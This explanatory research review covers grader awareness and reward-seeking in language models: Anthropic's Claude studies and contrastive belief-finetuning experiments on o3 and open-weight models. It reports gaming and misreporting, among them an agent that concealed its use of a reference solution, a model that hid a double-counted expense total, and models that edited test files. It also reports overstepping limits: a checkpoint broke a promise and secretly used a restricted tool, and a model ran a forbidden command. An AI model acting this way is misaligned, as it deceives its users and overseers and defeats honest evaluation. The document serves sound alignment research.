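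Anthropic's most detailed study came in June and concentrated on coding environments, each made up of a task, its tools and its grader. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards for general release. Anthropic studied a version of the model that differs from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could change the results significantly.

Anthropic had sorted these environments by how likely a model was to raise its reward by exploiting a language-model grader, based partly on each environment's prompts and objectives. Awareness of the grader was common mainly in environments where a model graded Claude's behavior. Nominal awareness, meaning awareness only that a grader exists, was considerably more common in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in the high-risk group. Most awareness was nominal,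 and the model almost never wrote it down.

In one exploitative case, a coding agent found the finished reference solution in the history of the files it was working on. Nothing forbade looking at it. The agent used it and explained its choice of a name partly by saying the name was reasonably concise. According to the verbalizer's description at that point, the reasoning had to look like "good engineering practice". The agent did not mention the reference solution in its final report to the user.

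If the argument about quirks is right, we would expect this concentration in high-risk environments. A judge of behaviour can have many unstated preferences, so a model has more to gain from guessing them than from guessing what a set of tests will check. However, Anthropic didn't assign tasks to the two groups at random. The high-risk prompts may look more like tests and so remind the model of grading, whether or not thinking about grading raises its reward. Giving the same prompts to two copies of a model, one trained with a behavioural judge and one without, would separate these explanations.

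Because the verbalizer might have invented some of the graders, Anthropic also used a method that doesn't depend on it. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions. One version added that this was a training episode. Others said that a language model would judge the style, or that the assistant was exploiting such a judge. Subtracting the plain phrase's activation from a longer one's gives a direction *v*, and the score for a token measures how closely its activation *h* points the same way:

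$$v = a_{\text{graded}} - a_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \text{score} = \cos(h-\bar h,\; v)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Scores were higher in high-risk environments than in low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, they were higher for transcripts that the first method had judged grader-aware. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer was making the graders up, though test-like prompts could have raised both measures.

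An attempt with sparse autoencoders found no usable signal. Anthropic suspects that grader awareness is too complex a concept for the features it had.

Awareness grew in the high-risk environments across snapshots taken during training, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also found a growing number of references to guidelines that appeared nowhere in the task, but it flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did. Noting that a grader exists brings no reward by itself, so the rise in nominal awareness could have accompanied some other change that training rewarded. The snapshots can't show whether awareness affected the model's behaviour, so Anthropic intervened on the activations.

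### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic picked three habits that it believed its graders were encouraging. The model flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, and declared that it was following the user's instructions. For example, it might write in a summary that the choice of a variable name was a judgment call, that it had taken care not to touch other files, and that it had done exactly what the user asked. These sentences don't change the code, and Anthropic doubts that they are desirable.

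The researchers then weakened the model's representation of a grader while it worked on a random sample of the high-risk environments. At every layer they pushed the activations away from a direction like those above:

$$h' = h - s\,v$$

They kept the strength *s* low enough that output quality hardly suffered. They tried three directions, taken from phrases about being graded in training, about exploiting a language-model judge, and about using a style that exploits such a judge. As a control, they used a direction with no relevant meaning, the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

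Suppressing grader awareness made all three habits less common in the text users see. It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behaviour, and the most specific of the three directions lowered it most. Anthropic observed, but did not measure, that the steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little effect on what its solutions contained or how it implemented them.

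This result comes closer than any earlier result to testing whether reasoning about a grader earns reward through presentation. The reward the model lost under suppression is a rough estimate of *b*(*m* − *h*) − *c*, the net gain from reasoning about the grader, and it was positive. However, there are reasons not to interpret it so simply.

The model's representation of a grader might act as a cue. Suppose the model has learned to write "this was a judgment call" whenever it recognises that a judge will assess its style. Weakening that representation would stop the model from writing the phrase, even if it never infers the judge's preferences. This would be more than a habit, because the model represents the grader, but it wouldn't be reasoning about the grader's preferences.

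Another limitation is that Anthropic suppressed the awareness in a model that had already learned to rely on it. A model trained from the start without that representation might have learned the same phrases as habits and received just as much reward. The experiment shows that the trained model's behaviour partly depends on awareness, but not that training needed awareness to produce it. The most specific phrase also mentions style as well as a judge, so part of its effect may come from making the model pay less attention to style in general.

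### More realistic prompts

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of the model's use inside the company. If a model shows a rewarded behaviour partly because it represents a grader, the behaviour may weaken when the model works for real users. Developers wouldn't mind losing these three habits, but they could lose a behaviour they want to keep in the same way.

Real use differs from training in many ways, so the researchers also ran a narrower test. They took prompts from the training environments, rewrote the user's message to sound more realistic, and added parts of the software that surrounds Claude in real use. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, as both had under suppression. Grader awareness, as the autoencoder measured it, fell only modestly.

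If awareness alone had produced the habits, they should have largely survived a modest drop in it. Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also influence the habits. For instance, a model might have learned to declare that it is following instructions whenever a request reads like a long, formal specification. That habit would weaken with a more natural request even if the model still represented a grader. The conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the autoencoder measure counts transcripts in which awareness appears, so it would miss any weakening that left awareness detectable.

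Anthropic sees no cause for concern about the model's alignment in these results and did not change training because of them. It recommends monitoring, since excessive grader awareness could affect how well behaviour learned in training carries over to real use. It also describes a more serious possibility, that a model aware of graders learns to exploit success criteria in general. There is no direct evidence on this in the study. Anthropic would expect its alignment tests to reveal such a tendency, unless the model recognised them as tests. A more direct test would be to strengthen the model's representation of a grader and check whether it cheats more.

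### The next model

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, the next model in the Opus line, reports about 3,200 simulated sessions in which one model probed Opus 5 and another judged its behaviour. Opus 5 visibly reasoned about pleasing a grader significantly less than the other recent Claude models in the comparison, but the judge could assess only what a model it was judging wrote.

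Anthropic applied the autoencoder to activations from transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot, and grouped the findings into themes. The first main theme was that the model represented its task as having a grader or hidden test to satisfy. Because the transcripts had already been flagged, this doesn't show how common the pattern was across training.

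In one case, a model auditing expenses noticed that overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The verbalizer produced the phrases "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned grading. The final report gave the double-counted total with no note. If those phrases are accurate, the model was guessing that its grader would overlook a substantive error, rather than catering to the grader's stylistic preferences.

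Signs of reasoning about graders also appeared outside training. During internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command that its instructions had forbidden. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was considering how a grader might see this, although no grader was scoring the session. The low awareness in earlier deployment transcripts therefore doesn't mean that such representations disappear once training ends.

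A model can also reason about its grader and decide not to exploit it. Anthropic reviewed 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and found 16 in which the model had discovered a way to score more points. In all 16, the model decided not to use the method, reasoning that this would be gaming the test or would defeat the purpose of the task.

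## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader prefers

When Anthropic weakened Mythos 5's representation of a grader, the result did not show whether the model had been working out what the grader liked or only responding to the presence of a grader. Changing what the model believes the grader prefers can distinguish between these explanations, because only behaviour that depends on that belief should change with it. The same test can distinguish a habit from a guess about what the grader likes.

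Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, call a model reward-seeking when its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This dependence comes in degrees and can vary by task, so a model might be reward-seeking on coding problems that resemble its training and much less so in ordinary chat. A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily cheat, because the grader may reward good work.

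### Hints in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a belief about its grader is to state that belief in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late checkpoint from o3's capability training for a random odd number. The prompt also included, in what looked like a stray block of metadata, a note that a "grader" rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

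Researchers studying the same training run used a toy environment of this kind in 2026 to test how far the model would go to get a reward. The user asked for one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt indicated that a different kind would be rewarded. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3 did. It still followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which the model decoded step by step in its chain of thought. The model sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that people would read its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the warning was probably a bluff.

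A model that decodes a hint or weighs up a threat seems to be doing more than following a habit, but such experiments are weak evidence about what training has done to it. Notes about grading are unusual, so the model may treat one as the point of the exercise or as a clue to what the user wants. It may also disbelieve the note. A capable model can recognise the conflict between the user and the grader as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see, in which case even siding with the user is a way of pleasing a grader.

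The longer paper on this work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), shows that the results can be unstable. The researchers gave the model short Python problems along with a statement that the grader rewarded one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed. When they told the model to please one party above all others, the test correctly identified that party. Without such an instruction, both early and late checkpoints of o3 favoured the grader's preferred style, but which checkpoint did so more strongly depended on where the statement appeared in the prompt. When it appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users was 56 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, while the gap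 between grader and leadership was 50 and 48. When it appeared in the system or developer message, where standing instructions go, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

The result even reversed for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. With the statement in the user's message, it favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over leadership by 19. After the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a subtle bug, it favoured users over the grader by 5 points and leadership over the grader by 9. That label shouldn't change the weight a model gives its grader's preferences, so the test must also be measuring something else.

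Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't show whether it grows, partly because the prompt results lack the growth they expected. That argument is unconvincing by itself, since the expectation could be wrong. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason to distrust the method. So is their finding that the late checkpoint followed instructions less reliably in general, which would shrink its gaps no matter how reward-seeking it was.

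### Beliefs learned from documents

Researchers can train a belief into the model instead of stating it in the prompt. In synthetic-document finetuning, they describe a fictional world in which some claim is true and have a language model turn the description into thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages. They then train the model under study to predict that text. Afterward, the model holds the belief even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so nothing in the prompt reveals the test.

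In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had used such documents to teach a model about invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of those biases, and it also exploited the ones left out of this training.

Separately learned habits can't explain this behavior, because training never rewarded the model for satisfying the held-out biases, which it had encountered only in the documents. The biases are also quirks in the strict sense, because adding chocolate doesn't improve a recipe that doesn't need it. So a model can learn a general policy of satisfying reward models' biases and apply it to biases it has only read about. But Marks and colleagues deliberately built such a model to test whether auditors could discover its aim, so their result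 doesn't show whether ordinary training produces the same policy.

Training documents can also change a model's behaviour by means other than its beliefs about the grader. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on text that discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. For the largest model in the main comparison, the share of responses that met the criteria for reward hacking was 4.7 percent before this training, 9.1 percent after the first set and 3.5 percent after the second.

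A model that reads about how models like itself behave may simply behave that way. Even the second set of documents increased the share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about reward, from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suspect this happened because some of those documents presented following the user's wishes as the best way to maximise reward. Text about graders may therefore make a model think about graders more often, whatever preferences the text describes.

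### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To address the first danger, Højmark and colleagues designed their documents to cover what graders and other parties reward or prefer, never what AI models do in response. They call their method contrastive synthetic-document finetuning because it uses two copies of a model and two competing preferences.

Their main example is a choice between two ways of building a list in Python. A list comprehension builds it in a single expression, such as `[2*n for n in numbers]`, while an explicit for-loop starts with an empty list and adds the items one by one. Both produce the same list. The other two choices are between single and double quotation marks, and between code that catches errors and code that stops when something goes wrong. The researchers treat all three as neutral style choices, although catching errors can change what a program does.

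At first, the researchers taught models the preference of only one party. This failed because the models assumed that other parties would agree. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read about a fictional European regulation requiring list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions might write them because it infers that users like them too.

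The contrastive design rules this out by setting the two preferences against each other:

1. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that a rival party prefers for-loops.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies solve the same programming problems, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The rival is OpenAI's leadership, European law, or the worldwide community of people who use AI coding tools. The claims in the documents are false and sometimes absurd. In one document, solutions with consistent comprehensions pass 96 percent of a grader's quality checks, and in another, an aviation regulator insists on for-loops. Both sides of a contest get the same amount of text, about 4,600 documents or ten million tokens each.

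Write *R* for the share of answers with a feature *f*, such as comprehensions. *G* is the grader, *D* is the rival, the subscript *f* marks a preference for the feature, and ¬*f* marks a preference for its opposite. The grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 50 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A pure habit cancels out, so a model that writes comprehensions at the same rate whatever it believes has a gap of zero, whether that rate is 65 or 100 percent. A negative gap means the rival has more influence than the grader.

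The gap is a relative measure, so a model that cared equally about its grader and its users would also score zero. The gap would not detect reward-seeking in a model that cared about its grader but cared even more about somebody else.

Percentages also leave little room to move near 0 and 100, so for most comparisons Højmark and colleagues use log-odds. If the first copy's rate is *R*₁ and the second copy's is *R*₂, the gap becomes

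$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

On this scale, a rise from 50 to 54 percent is about 0.16, and a rise from 95 to 99 percent is about 1.65. To avoid infinite values when a feature appears in every answer or in none, they calculate each rate as if there were one more answer with the feature and one more without it.

### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, taken from the period when metagaming had increased. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these set the coding task in an ethically awkward situation, such as filing a compliance report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceed the legal limit, but the researchers measured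 only the style of the code here. They calculated the gap for each pairing on each evaluation from about 1,800 answers, about 300 per copy.

The grader gap, averaged over the 14 evaluations, rose against all three rivals. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less and stayed near zero. The next table gives the estimated probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. The right-hand column gives the same estimate for only the answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference from the documents in its chain of thought.

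| Pairing | All answers | Answers with correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grader against users | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Grader against OpenAI leadership | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Grader against EU law | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users against OpenAI leadership | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| Users against EU law | 0.980 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI leadership against EU law | 0.835 | 0.598 |

Users very probably gained some influence over EU law as well, though much less than the grader did.

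Results also varied between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On short Python problems, the probability that the gap between grader and users grew was 1.000 for every grader pairing. On exercises from a public coding benchmark, it was between 0.598 and 0.806. On a set of ethical dilemmas, it was 0.171, so the gap more likely shrank than grew.

These probabilities account only for randomness in the sampled answers. The researchers trained one copy per setting, and another copy trained on the same claims might have behaved differently. To estimate this variation, they trained a smaller model five times on the same pair of claims. Its final rate of comprehensions stayed between 82 and 86 percent. The true variation is probably larger, because any two of the five runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents and all five used an earlier version of the training recipe.

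The rise might only reflect later checkpoints remembering the documents better. All four checkpoints could say what the grader preferred when asked directly, but the last one mentioned the documents more often while solving problems. On the ten added tasks, it did so in about 11 percent of its longest chains of thought, compared with 1 percent for the first. The right-hand column of the table addresses this difference, though on those tasks the filter keeps at most 1.1 percent of the first checkpoint's answers and leaves several tasks with none. The rise also remained when the researchers compared chains of thought of similar length and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds.

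Another explanation is harder to rule out. Graders are more closely associated with code than users or executives are, so a model that becomes more focused on software might recall facts about graders more readily without caring more about their approval. In their chains of thought, the checkpoints almost never mentioned what users, leadership or EU law preferred. Højmark and colleagues suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected to code, but they haven't run that test. They consider this explanation less likely because the gap also rose on the added tasks, which aren't routine programming, but those tasks still required code.

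### Models with known aims

Nobody knew in advance how reward-seeking o3 was, so the researchers also needed models for which they knew the right answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please graders had an 81-point gap in favour of graders over users on comprehensions.

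The results for the version trained to please users were less clear. On the other three evaluations it still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the unmodified model had, so training had moved it in the right direction. The researchers think the problem lies in this version rather than in the measurement, because it was also the least consistent when they asked it directly whom it served. That explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the unexpected result.

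Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues then ran the same document training on these models and on the originals, and measured the grader gap on comprehensions with about 1,000 answers from each copy:

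| Model | Original: average grader gap | Reward hacker: average grader gap |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Before seeing any documents, the gpt-oss model seemed to Redwood more inclined to reward hack than Kimi, which is consistent with gpt-oss's larger change. The documents may also have been less relevant to Kimi because they are about OpenAI's graders and leadership. On one evaluation, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative after the reward-hacking training, partly because it almost never wrote error-catching code there, regardless of what it believed.

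A habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model switch from for-loops to comprehensions when its beliefs about the grader change. The documents never mentioned test files, and Redwood's tests didn't reward either style. Training on one weakness in a grader therefore seems to have taught the gpt-oss model something more general about satisfying graders, as it had the model that Marks and colleagues built. Unlike that model, the gpt-oss model wasn't told about reward-model biases during the training that produced the behaviour. But a grader whose test file the model can edit fails to judge substance, which gives the model far more to exploit than a small preference for headings would. We can therefore infer little from this result about what a model would learn from a grader that judges substance correctly.

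### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers next tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The test was a coding task that the model could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

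| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each condition had about 300 answers, so the sampling error is roughly ±7 points on the early checkpoint's 16-point gap and ±5 points on the late checkpoint's 78-point gap. On a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

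In one chain of thought, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its word. It made the promise, explicitly planned to break it, and used the tool without telling the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, and most chains of thought are harder to interpret.

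The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded completion as it had before reading any documents. It may have assumed this about its grader all along, as a model might after long training on tests. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often under either belief than it had originally. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. If so, each copy's percentage is a poor guide to how the original model would behave, but the gap between the copies is still informative because both read similar amounts about honesty.

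This experiment tests a preference that matters more than coding style. A model could switch from for-loops to comprehensions simply because it has no reason to prefer either. But a grader that rewards a broken promise is wrong about something important, and the documents made clear that the leadership would object strongly. The late checkpoint had just learned this and usually broke the promise anyway.

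### Trained urges and beliefs about the grader

In 2026, these results became part of a public argument about what models learn from reinforcement learning. One critic distinguished reflexes, which stay the same in every situation, from flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts as the model learns more. The critic thought most of the annoying behaviour that people notice in daily use is reflex. For instance, Claude models overuse certain phrases. When a reader explains that the phrases put them off, the model agrees, explains well why they don't work, and then uses them again, which the critic argued it would not do if it wanted to please anyone.

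The critic also argued that a model that treated every request as a graded test would spend much of its time looking for answer keys that don't exist, and would be close to useless. Yet the same models that cheat in evaluations are helpful in ordinary work, where they seldom try to cheat. The critic suggested that models pursue reward flexibly in settings that look graded and behave quite differently elsewhere.

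One of the measurement's authors replied that the critic gave too much weight to personal experience, since other users regularly see models cheat on everyday programming tasks. The author also argued that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cited the contrastive experiments as more rigorous evidence. The critic had already accepted that point, but they still disagreed about how often models behave this way and in which settings.

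Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks. They take the honesty results as a sign that the change during o3's training may extend beyond coding, but they didn't measure it in ordinary conversation. A model could easily show a large gap on Python problems and still have fixed verbal tics in conversation.

The phrases that persist after a user objects to them are also weaker evidence for reflexes than they appear. Telling a model that the user dislikes a phrase changes its belief about the user, not about the grader. If the model wrote for its grader and believed the grader still liked the phrase, it would keep using it. The critic anticipated part of this by arguing that even a model trying to convince a judge that the user was satisfied should adapt to the user. That holds only if the judge considers this user's tastes rather than rewarding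 the phrase everywhere.

The contrastive method could test whether a model overuses a phrase out of trained habit or because it believes graders reward it. Researchers would train two copies of the model on opposite claims about whether graders reward the phrase. If both copies kept using it equally often, the overuse would be a trained habit. If the copy that believed graders disliked the phrase stopped using it, the overuse would have depended on a belief about the grader. The experiments so far have used style choices that probably had no strong habit behind them. They show that a belief about the grader can change a choice when the model has little existing preference, but not whether it can override a preference that training has reinforced thousands of times.

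The documents could also teach the model something between an urge and a belief. After reading thousands of documents that mention graders and comprehensions together, it could learn to write comprehensions whenever it detects that it is being graded, without wanting to satisfy anyone. If later checkpoints detected grading more often in coding tasks, their gaps would grow for that reason alone. The chains of thought in which the model reasons from the grader's preference to its own choice are evidence against this explanation, but such reasoning appeared in a minority of answers and may not have caused the choice.

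### The graders themselves never varied

All these experiments change a model's beliefs after the training of interest is over, rather than the graders used during that training. They therefore don't directly test the argument that a consistent quirk in the grader should lead training to favour either a habit or reasoning about the grader. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of o3's graders by length, format or tone, and nobody has trained a second o3 under graders without those preferences. The rise in o3's grader gap could have come from hidden tests, which reward thinking about what will be checked even when the grader has no quirks. The rise was also observed in only one training run of one model.

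Redwood's models come closest to a comparison, since each has an original version that didn't go through the extra training. But that training changed many things at once, and its graders had a flaw that concerned substance rather than style.

A direct experiment would train several versions of one model on identical problems, with graders that all judged correctness in the same way. The first version's grader would judge only correctness. The second's would also always give a small bonus for, say, headings. The third version would have two graders with opposite preferences and a clue in each prompt to which one was grading, and the fourth would have the same two graders with no clue. Researchers could then use contrastive documents about an unrelated preference, such as quotation marks, to measure each version's grader gap at several points in training.

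If the earlier arithmetic is right, the constant bonus should mostly produce a habit and leave the grader gap close to that of the version without a quirk. The gap should grow most with two graders and a readable clue, provided the clues vary too much for separate habits to cover them. A large gap under the constant bonus would count against this account, because it would mean that a single unchanging preference is enough to make a model act on what it believes its grader prefers.
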